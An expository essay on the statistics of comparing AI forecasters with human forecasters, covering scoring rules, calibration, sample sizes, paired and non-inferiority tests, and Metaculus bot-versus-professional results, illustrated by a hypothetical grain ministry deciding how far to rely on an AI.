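# How Much Resolved Evidence Is Needed Before Trusting an AI Forecaster over Human Judgment

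## Resolved forecasts, scores and the decision to hand over

An AI forecaster is a computer system that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Most combine a large language model with search tools and a set research routine. Governments and companies have long asked people for such probabilities, and the best-documented of these people are superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. As of late 2026, AI forecasters are close to top humans on public tests, though the margins are disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected that the human forecasts in the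 comparison dated from 2024. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of professional forecasters outperformed a team of bots, but by a margin well within chance.

Suppose a food ministry buys emergency grain whenever the chance of its main supplier banning exports within three months passes 30 per cent. The ministry's analysts have estimated that chance for years. This week their estimate is 20 per cent, while an AI system on trial gives 40, so the ministry would buy today only if it relied on the AI. It needs to know what track record would justify letting the AI's estimate trigger the purchase.

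### One outcome and many

Suppose the ministry waits, and a month later the supplier bans exports. The analysts' figure of 20 per cent may still have been exactly right, since events with that probability happen one time in five. A ban is twice as likely if the AI's 40 per cent was right, so an observer who began evenly split between the two figures should now favour the AI's by two to one. Had there been no ban, the observer should have favoured the analysts' figure by four to three, because the chances of no ban were 80 per cent on their figure and 60 per cent on the AI's. Neither result comes near to settling which source the ministry should use next time, and nobody can run the same quarter again to find out.

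The ministry can collect many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are on record, and compare how the two sources did across all of them. The comparison gives evidence of how reliable the forecaster is, which is only indirect evidence about this week's forecast of 40 per cent.

Telling which forecaster is better takes a long time when few questions resolve. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it takes for American presidential elections, generously assuming that each forecaster's skill is fixed and that elections are independent. It compares a forecaster who calls three winners in four with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 per cent chance of being ahead, a 12.5 per cent chance of being behind and a 50 per cent chance of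 being level. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for the forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. Distinguishing a forecaster who calls 89 per cent of winners from one who calls 85 per cent takes 2,588 years.

Berry (2024) disputed this pessimism in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that various statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in reasonable time and that forecasts which have survived many cycles are probably informative. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. Telling a very good forecaster from guesswork takes as few as six elections on Grimmer and colleagues' own figures, while telling two good forecasters apart takes hundreds. A ministry that compares a capable AI with capable analysts has the harder task. Its advantage over election forecasters is that it can put hundreds of questions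 about ports, prices and harvests to both sides within a year. However, most of those will not be the question it cares about, which creates a separate problem.

### Scoring a question by hand

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all questions ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25. The main alternative is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

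Suppose the AI forecasts 0.8, the human forecasts 0.6, and the event happens. The AI's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the human's is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The score difference is the AI's score minus the human's on the same question. Here it is −0.12, and a negative difference means that the AI did better. If the event had not happened, the AI would have scored worse than the human because its forecast was higher.

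| Score and outcome | AI (0.8) | Human (0.6) | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.28 |
| Log, event happens | 0.22 | 0.51 | −0.29 |
| Log, event does not happen | 1.61 | 0.92 | +0.69 |

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the AI forecasts 0.8, the human forecasts 0.6, and the true probability is 0.8, the AI's Brier score will be better by 0.12 four times in five and worse by 0.28 one time in five. Its expected advantage is therefore only 0.04. Any single question will show one of the two much larger differences, and one time in five it will favour the human, whose probability was wrong.

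Statistical comparisons of two forecasters use the difference between their scores because a score on its own is hard to interpret. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that how impressive an 85 per cent hit rate is depends entirely on how hard the questions were, and that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same question removes much of that problem, since both faced the same difficulty.

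Published scores also come on different scales. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones above. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the sign so that higher is better. ForecastBench uses an index on which a perfect forecaster earns 100 and one who always says 50 per cent earns 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters on that index and 68.8 for the best AI systems. He explains that a forecaster who gave 68.9 per cent to a string of events that all happened would also earn 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems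 is less than 0.001.

### Proper scoring rules

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would write down whatever suited the verification system instead of what they thought would happen, which he called "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports p, their expected Brier score is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which simplifies to (p − 0.6)² + 0.24. Lower scores are better, and this expression is smallest at p = 0.6.

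The unsquared distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. The same person's expected distance is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so someone who believed the probability was 0.6 would score best by claiming certainty. A developer who tuned an AI system on this measure would train it to overstate its confidence, and a ministry that judged its analysts by the measure would reward them for doing the same.

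The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data. Properness guarantees only that forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. It does not determine how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. Suppose a type of event happens once in a hundred times, and one system always gives it one chance in ten thousand while another always gives it five in a hundred. The first system has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.010 against 0.012, because its forecasts are closer to 1 per cent. The second has the better log score, 0.081 against 0.092, because the first system receives a penalty of 9.2 each time the event happens. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something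 that then happens gets an infinite log score, and no later success can bring the average back down. The ministry should choose between the scores before it sees the results, based on what it would lose when a supposedly negligible event happens.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. Brier showed how to check this with a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability below 20 per cent, it rained 7 per cent of the time. When they gave it 80 per cent or more, it rained only half the time. Higher forecasts did go with more rain, so the forecasters knew something, but they overstated how much, and a user who took "80 per cent" literally would have been misled. Brier advised such forecasters to adjust their probability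 scale.

This kind of miscalibration matters a great deal to the grain ministry, because its rule depends on whether a forecast is above or below 30 per cent. But good calibration is not enough. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished between occasions, scored 0.19. The Brier score reflects both calibration and whether forecasts move far enough from the average to be useful, and a buyer needs evidence of both from a vendor.

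### Three claims that people merge

"The AI forecasts better than our analysts" can mean three things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Benchmarks can most directly support a claim about average accuracy, namely that the AI's mean score is lower than the humans' over some set of resolved questions. The claim applies to that set, and to similar questions if the set is a fair sample of them.

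A forecaster with the better average score can still be worse on the questions a particular user faces. Imagine a test of 100 questions, 90 on general news and 10 on food exports. If the score difference averages −0.02 on the news questions and +0.10 on the export questions, the overall difference is −0.008, and the AI comes out ahead. The grain ministry would still do better to keep its analysts, who are more accurate on exports. Grimmer and colleagues show that, similarly, one election forecaster can be better than another on the average state and worse on who becomes president, because a few swing states decide the national result while the average includes many easy states. Good Judgment, which takes its question topics from decision-makers, makes a similar complaint about public benchmarks. The form of the question can matter as much as its subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting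 Agenda*, holds that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but reports that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Ministries often ask conditional questions, such as "If we buy now, will the price jump?"

Better scores do not by themselves show that decisions will improve. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between what forecasters believe and what they report; quality, the match between forecasts and events; and value, the benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency and average scores measure quality, but neither measures value. Palmer and Richardson (2014),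 in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Their examples include a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane.

Under the ministry's 30 per cent rule, a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. In the question scored above, the AI's 0.8 scored much better than the human's 0.6, but the ministry would have bought the grain either way because both forecasts were above 30 per cent. An AI could win every question like that for a year without changing a purchase. A more accurate AI could even do harm. If the true chance of a ban is 35 per cent, an AI forecast of 29 per cent is much closer than the analysts' forecast of 60 per cent, but only the analysts' forecast leads to the purchase the rule calls for. Such cases are probably the exception, and better probabilities should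 tend to help over many decisions. To measure how much they help, a ministry has to replay its own past decisions with each set of forecasts and compare what they would have cost.

### How much to hand over

The evidence a ministry needs also depends on how it plans to use the AI's forecasts. The lightest use is as advice, where analysts see the AI's probability and reasons before giving their own. Good Judgment says it works roughly this way, using AI from question generation to report writing but always keeping humans in the loop for client work. The relevant comparison is then between analysts with the AI's help and the same analysts without it, which requires a different experiment from comparing the AI with humans. Even an AI that is somewhat worse than the analysts may improve their forecasts if it notices things they miss.

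People can ignore advice, and they are most tempted to when it contradicts them. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. They gave 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question lay outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. He may well have been right about the question, but even a forecaster with good scores changes very few decisions if people accept its answers only when they like them.

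At the next stage, the AI's forecast becomes the default and triggers the purchase unless an official steps in and records a reason. The ministry then keeps records of both the AI's forecasts and the officials' overrides, and can score both. If the overrides improve the average score, officials are catching real errors, but if they worsen it, they are reducing accuracy and the ministry may want to narrow the grounds for overriding. Because overrides should be rare, the ministry will rely on them for a long time without good evidence that they work.

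Under full delegation, the ministry makes purchases based on the AI's probabilities without anyone reviewing them. Nothing limits the effect of the AI's worst errors on spending, even those any analyst would have caught at a glance, so a good average is no longer enough and the ministry needs support for all three claims. How strong that support must be depends on how bad a wrong or missed purchase would be. Delegation also removes the process of forecasting, which Harford argues is often valuable in addition to the number, because a good exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. And once the analysts stop forecasting, the ministry gets no new score differences. To keep checking that the switch was right, it has to keep paying some analysts to make forecasts it no longer uses for purchases.

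## How many independent questions separate two forecasters

The number of questions the grain ministry needs to find out whether its analysts or the AI forecast better depends on how much better one forecaster is on a typical question, and on how much the difference in their scores varies with chance in each outcome. We can calculate both quantities exactly in a simple case.

### The calculation

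Suppose an event has a true probability of q. The AI forecasts exactly q, and the human's forecast differs from q by g. If q is 0.7 and the human says 0.6, then g is 0.1. The AI's Brier score minus the human's is then −0.07 when the event happens and +0.13 when it does not. Weighting these by their chances of 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average of −0.01, which is −g², so the AI's expected advantage is the square of the human's error.

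The two possible score differences are 2g, or 0.20, apart. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of q(1 − q), so the score difference has a variance of 4g²q(1 − q). Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.092 here. On a single question, luck typically changes the score difference about nine times as much as skill does.

Averaging over n independent questions leaves the expected advantage unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. The result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The conventional test declares a difference when the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5 per cent of the time if the two forecasters were equally good. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually ask for 80 per cent.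 To reach that, the true advantage has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting g² equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × 4q(1 − q) / g²

where 7.84 is 2.80 squared. For events with a true probability of 0.7, the formula gives these figures:

| Human's error (g) | AI's expected advantage (g²) | Standard deviation on one question | Questions needed |
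|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.183 | about 165 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.092 | about 660 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.046 | about 2,630 |

Halving the gap between the two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to separate them. When the human's error falls from 10 points to 5, the AI's advantage falls to a quarter, because it depends on the square of the error, while the noise only halves. The advantage is then half as large relative to the noise. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, making up that factor of two takes four times as many questions. A gap of 1 point would take about 66,000 questions.

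The formula can also give the gap that a fixed number of questions can detect. With 300 questions, which the ministry might manage in a year, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 15 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a simple way to report whether a test is large enough, which is to divide the number of questions it has by the number it needs. To detect a gap of 10 points, the ministry needs 660 questions, so its ratio is 300 to 660, or 0.45.

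The number of questions needed also depends on the true probability, q. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 questions when q is 0.5 and about 280 when q is 0.9. The advantage of near-certain questions is smaller in practice, because good forecasters seldom differ by 10 points on them, and very small probabilities create other difficulties.

### Without a perfect forecaster

The table understates how many questions a test may need because it assumes the AI always forecasts the true probability. Suppose instead that the true probability is 70 per cent, the AI forecasts 60 and the human 82. The AI is closer, by 10 points against 12, and its expected score advantage is 0.12² − 0.10², or 0.0044. But the two forecasts are 22 points apart, so the score difference varies widely with the outcome, and the test needs about 16,500 questions. The number is so large because the midpoint of the two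 forecasts, 71 per cent, is only one point from the true probability. If the human had forecast 58 per cent, erring in the same direction as the AI, about 140 questions would be enough, because the AI's expected advantage would be the same but the score difference would vary much less.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the same variance and then bounds it without knowing the true probabilities. Since 4q(1 − q) is never more than 1, the standard error of the average score difference is at most δ/√n, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two forecasts. The ministry can calculate this bound from the forecasts alone, before any question resolves. If its analysts and the AI typically differ by 10 points, the standard error over 100 questions is at most 0.01, and an average score difference beyond 0.02 would be hard to attribute to chance.

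MacKay applies this to his own record. His mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and he won the one for the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002. He concludes that he was probably lucky.

The bound covers only luck in the outcomes. An AI's advantage also varies from question to question, and any claim about questions outside the test has to allow for that. The usual solution is to measure the standard deviation of the score differences in a pilot or in earlier data, and use n ≈ 7.84 × (standard deviation / difference)². In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), a study of whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another, the standard deviation of the paired differences in log score ranged from 0.117 to 0.308 across four set-ups. With 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, the smallest change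 the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was between 0.023 and 0.061, depending on the set-up. One set-up showed a non-significant improvement of 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.237. Detecting a true effect of that size with 80 per cent power would take about 910 questions.

### Why both should answer the same questions

All these figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. Suppose the ministry scored the AI on one set and its analysts on another, and that every event in both sets had a 70 per cent chance. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take 3,300 questions in each set if the analysts' forecasts were too low and 8,600 if they were too high, compared with 660 when both answer the same questions. In practice, one set would also be harder than the other, which would add noise to the comparison.

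Pairing two forecasters' scores on the same events reduces the variance of the difference between them because the forecasters share some of their luck. When an event that both thought likely fails to happen, both scores get worse, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it for all comparisons of language models. In his example, two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and by his formula pairing halves the variance of the difference. Two competent forecasters scored on the same events probably have a higher correlation, which would reduce the variance further.

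Pairing can also reveal a difference between forecasters that is hard to see in their separate confidence intervals. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, scored several models on 1,499 questions. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.141 to 0.157. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155, with an interval from 0.146 to 0.163. Although the intervals overlap for most of their length, GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.1 per cent of draws when the researchers bootstrapped the results, redrawing the set of questions at random 10,000 times. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on another forecasting system, explains how this can happen. A forecaster who is always 1 per cent closer to the outcome has a small but steady advantage, which shows up in question-by-question differences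 but not in a comparison of two separate intervals.

A larger gap can be less certain when it is measured on fewer questions. On 500 of the same questions, Bosse and colleagues tested whether a model forecasts better after researching a few narrower sub-questions. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a bigger difference than the one between the two GPT-5 models, but the version with sub-questions scored better in only 94.4 per cent of the draws. Bosse and colleagues call this significant in their abstract, though a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would require about 97.5 per cent.

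Running the AI several times on each question and averaging its answers also reduces the noise from the AI's own variability. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 13 percentage points with one answer per question, and using ten answers cuts it nearly in half. Forecasting should benefit less than his examples, which are tests with known right answers, because much of the noise in forecasting comes from the event, which happens only once.

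### Winning and being shown to be better

The better forecaster will usually finish ahead long before a test can show that it is better. For the AI that is exactly right and the human who is 10 points off, with true probabilities of 0.7, the approximate chances are these:

| Questions | AI has the better average | Test shows that the AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 12% |
| 100 | 86% | 19% |
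| 400 | 99% | 59% |
| 660 | over 99% | 80% |

Finishing ahead is weaker evidence of skill than the first column of percentages may suggest, because each of two equally good forecasters would finish ahead half the time. An observer who began evenly split between "the AI is 10 points better" and "they are equal" should, after seeing the AI win over 100 questions, favour the first by only about 1.7 to one. The size of the winning margin adds information, which the significance test takes into account. In Wilson's results, the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93 per cent of the time.

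Other calculations give similar rates for how often the better forecaster loses. With true probabilities of 0.5, MacKay finds that someone who is 10 points off beats a perfect forecaster 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions and 2 per cent over 400. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question tournaments with true probabilities spread from 5 to 95 per cent. A perfect forecaster beat one with a typical error of 5 points 73 per cent of the time, and one with an error of 10 points 87 per cent of the time. When both were imperfect, with errors of 10 and 15 points, the better one won 78 per cent of the time.

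In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, Nikos Bosse simulated both the forecasters' scores and the statistical test used to compare them. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and an outcome for each. One forecaster knew the true probabilities, and four others saw them with increasing amounts of random noise. He added the noise to the logarithm of the odds because a move from 94.5 to 99.5 per cent, which takes the odds from 17 to one to 199 to one, is a far larger change in confidence than a move from 50 to 55 per cent, which takes them from evens to 1.2 to one. He then compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one for different numbers of questions, using the log score and a paired t-test, the standard test of whether an average difference is distinguishable from zero.

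With 100 questions, which Bosse considers a lot for a tournament, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8 per cent of the repetitions. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so in about 24 per cent. Differences in skill were also easier to detect here than in any real tournament, because one forecaster was perfect and every question was independent.

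A reader of the piece asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect with 100 questions. A reply in the discussion said that a consistent error of 10 points does matter, and that standard tests struggle to detect even that. Such an error matters to the grain ministry because it can move a forecast across the ministry's 30 per cent threshold. It would help the ministry to decide before the test what is the smallest difference that would change its purchases, because its sample should be large enough to detect that difference.

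### Small edges over a strong opponent

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out how many forecasts an AI agent needs to show that it beats Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They define the agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. Their formula is

n ≈ 6.18 × 4q(1 − q) × d² / edge²

where d is the distance between the agent's forecast and the market price. They set q at 0.5, where outcomes are noisiest, and d at 15 percentage points, and they assume that the markets are independent. The formula then reduces to 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The 6.18 replaces 7.84 because they use a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the agent is better and so sets a lower bar. With the two-sided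 test used above, 350 becomes about 440.

These figures are higher than the earlier table would suggest. In that table, an advantage of 0.01 took 660 questions, because a perfect forecaster gained it by differing from the human by only 10 points. Here the agent differs from the market by 15 points however small its edge is, so the noise stays the same as the edge shrinks, and halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed.

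The assumptions also make an edge of 0.02 look easier to achieve than it probably is. If every question were alike, an agent that disagreed with the market by 15 points would have that edge only if it were within about 1 point of the truth and the market were 14 points off. Heavily traded markets are unlikely to be that wrong on a typical question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect edges over such markets to be small, and they calculate that edges of 0.003 to 0.008 would take between 2,200 and 15,500 forecasts to detect. Those edges come from a simulation of 350 forecasts per agent, in which the three best agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, none significantly. The simulated agents are named after real models, but the numbers do not measure any model's ability.

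The leading AI systems and the superforecasters on ForecastBench are even closer, with Brier scores less than 0.001 apart. If two forecasters typically differed by 10 points, confirming a true gap of 0.001 could take as many as 78,000 independent questions by MacKay's bound, which is more than any human team will answer.

### Where the questions come from

Resolved questions are plentiful, but few were answered by both the ministry's analysts and the AI before anyone knew the outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws its sample of 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. The analysts never forecast those events, and they cannot do so fairly now that the outcomes are public. The AI may not be able to either, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests in several ways.

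Skilled human forecasters are expensive. In 2024 Metaculus gave AI systems more than 300 questions in one quarter, but paid its ten professional forecasters to answer only 100 of them. Metaculus says a typical tournament has 50 questions. Published claims that AI matches human forecasters rest on similar numbers of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' analyses and other research, lists a system that scored 0.0934 against a human crowd's 0.0952 on 177 past questions. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference in scores could be as large as 0.0075, about four times the observed difference. The review also cites a live comparison of another system, AIA Forecaster, with market prices on 64 questions. AIA Forecaster's developers considered this too few questions to separate the two.

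Waiting for outcomes also limits the number of resolved questions, and counting early results can mislead. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions asking whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20 per cent chance. After one year, about two of the events will have happened, and no question can have resolved "no" yet. A forecaster who said 50 per cent on every question will then score better than one who correctly said 20. Metaculus therefore leaves each question out of its comparison until the question's scheduled date.

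AI systems can now write the questions. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and had AI agents with web access propose up to seven rough questions from each. Other agents added precise resolution conditions, which produced 14,073 draft questions. More agents rated every draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. The researchers kept only drafts with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions. The writing took less than a week, and the questions resolved within about three months.

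Three AI agents then looked up each outcome, and a fourth settled disagreements. To check the results, a human expert resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The expert found that three should have been annulled (thrown out because nobody could determine the answer) and that the AI agents had got four wrong. The researchers estimate from this sample that 3.9 per cent of the questions need annulling (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 8.4), compared with about 8 per cent of Metaculus' human-written questions. They estimate the error rate of the automatic resolution at 4.9 per cent (interval 1.6 to 9.8). Resolving by hand took 13 minutes per question, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

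Resolution errors, unlike luck, do not average out as questions are added. Of the four errors, two were questions that should have been annulled and two had yes and no reversed. Suppose 2 per cent of outcomes are reversed. An event with a true chance of 70 per cent will then be recorded as happening 69.2 per cent of the time. An AI that correctly forecasts 70 per cent should beat a human who says 60 and a human who says 80 by 0.0100 each, but it will seem to beat the first by 0.0084 and the second by 0.0116. The errors favour the less confident forecaster, and the distortion of 0.0016 is larger than the gap between the leading systems and superforecasters. For differences that small, resolving questions more accurately may improve the comparison more than adding questions.

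Generated questions that depend on the same events carry less information than the same number of independent questions. The set includes 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, for example.

Even with automation, the analysts still have to make their own forecasts. At 20 minutes per question, one analyst needs 220 hours to answer 660 questions, and a team of five whose forecasts the ministry averages needs 1,100. To compare the analysts with the AI, the ministry has to resolve only the questions on which their probabilities differ, because the score difference on the rest is zero whatever happens. If they agree on 700 of 1,000 questions, the test is in effect one of 300, though the ministry needs the other 700 outcomes as well if it wants to check either side's calibration.

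## Superiority, non-inferiority and what a tie shows

Suppose the grain ministry puts 100 questions to its analysts and to the AI and finds no statistically significant difference between their scores. This does not show that the two are equally good, though the vendor may call it a tie, because the test was only designed to detect whether one side was better. To find out whether the AI is about as good as the analysts, the ministry needs a different test, and someone must decide beforehand how much worse the AI can score than the analysts and still be acceptable.

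### Four questions, one interval

The ministry can ask whether the AI is better than the analysts, worse than them, equivalent to them, or at least good enough. It can answer all four questions from the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's advantage, where a positive advantage means the AI scored better. To test for equivalence or "good enough", the ministry must also set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it would accept, before it sees the data.

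| Question | Test | The answer is yes if the whole interval lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI better? | Superiority | above zero |
| Is the AI worse? | Inferiority | below zero |
| Are the two equally good, give or take the margin? | Equivalence | between minus the margin and plus the margin |
| Is any shortfall smaller than the margin? | Non-inferiority | above minus the margin |

A superiority test starts by assuming that the two forecasters are equal, while a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the AI is worse by at least the margin. If the ministry asks too few questions, the data will not overturn either assumption, so the superiority test leaves the assumption of equality in place and the AI fails the non-inferiority test. A buyer who is thinking of replacing people should prefer the non-inferiority test, because an AI cannot pass it just because evidence is lacking.

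An AI can also be both worse than the analysts and non-inferior to them. If the margin is 3 points and the interval for the AI's advantage runs from −2 to −0.5, the analysts are better, but by less than the ministry said would matter.

Claims of parity often rest on a failure to find a difference. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) makes clear that the claim of parity on ForecastBench does too. Establishing equivalence would require specifying a margin and showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it.

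### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run the longest series of such comparisons, now called FutureEval. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer about 100 of the questions that Metaculus gives to AI bots. In Spring 2026, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's bot questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

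Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. The two teams' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what happened. This is the difference in log scores, multiplied by 100 and with the sign reversed, so that a positive number favours the bots.

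A score of −5 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 5 per cent less probability than the professionals did, such as 57 per cent where the professionals gave 60. At −20, the bots would have given 49 per cent. An average of −5 could come from a shortfall of about that size on every question or from one very bad forecast. If the teams agreed on 98 questions, and on one more the professionals gave 70 per cent to what happened while the bots gave 0.5 per cent, the average over all 99 would be −5.

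These are the results of every season in which the professionals took part:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 (one-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
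| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (from the p-value) | 0.935 (two-sided) |

Metaculus changed the rules between quarters. In Q3 2024, it compared a team of nine bots with the professionals on 113 questions. In Q4, the "team" was a single bot, and the comparison used 96 questions. Until Q1 2025, all questions had yes-or-no answers. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus then added numeric and multiple-choice questions.

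The choice of test can determine whether a lead counts as significant. Metaculus reported that the professionals' lead in Q4 2024 was not significant. The p-value was 0.079, and the interval for that season shows that it was two-sided. The next season, Metaculus used a one-sided test, which is less demanding. That test would have given a p-value of about 0.04 for Q4 2024, and Metaculus could have reported the professionals' lead as significant.

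The first four seasons show no clear trend. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout, and −15 lies inside all four intervals. The 18.8-point improvement between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck, because it is about four times its standard error. Rankings of individual forecasters moved in the same direction. All ten professionals outscored every bot in Q2 2025, nine did in Spring 2026, and Wilson reports that only four did in Summer 2026.

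### Two ties that differ

Neither the Q4 2024 nor the Spring 2026 comparison found a significant difference between the bots and the professionals, and each used just under 100 questions. The Q4 interval is consistent with bots that were almost 19 points worse than the professionals, while the Spring interval rules out a shortfall of more than 5 points. The Spring interval is narrower because the scores varied less from question to question, with an implied standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with 49 in Q4 2024. The variation presumably fell because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals'.

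A small test can easily produce a tie even when one side is better. In Q2 2025 the professionals won by 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 42. If that was the true gap, a test with only ten questions would show no significant difference about seven times in ten. Alexander inferred a "statistical dead heat" from a Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions in which humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Even with a standard deviation as low as 18, fifty questions would leave the gap uncertain by about 5 points in each direction. Alexander may be right that humans and AIs are now close, but a tournament that small can't distinguish a tie from a modest lead.

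The table below shows how the Spring 2026 result changes with the number of questions if the average stays at −1.25 and the standard deviation at 18.

| Questions | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Within a 5-point margin? | Within a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −8.7 to 6.2 | no | not shown | not shown |
| 99 (actual) | −4.9 to 2.4 | no | yes | not shown |
| 500 | −2.8 to 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
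| 1,650 | −2.1 to −0.4 | yes, bots worse | yes | yes |

The bots are equally good in every row. With 25 questions, a vendor could advertise a tie, but a careful buyer could conclude almost nothing from it. The buyer would have far better grounds for using the bot after 1,650 questions, even though the vendor would then have to admit that it is worse.

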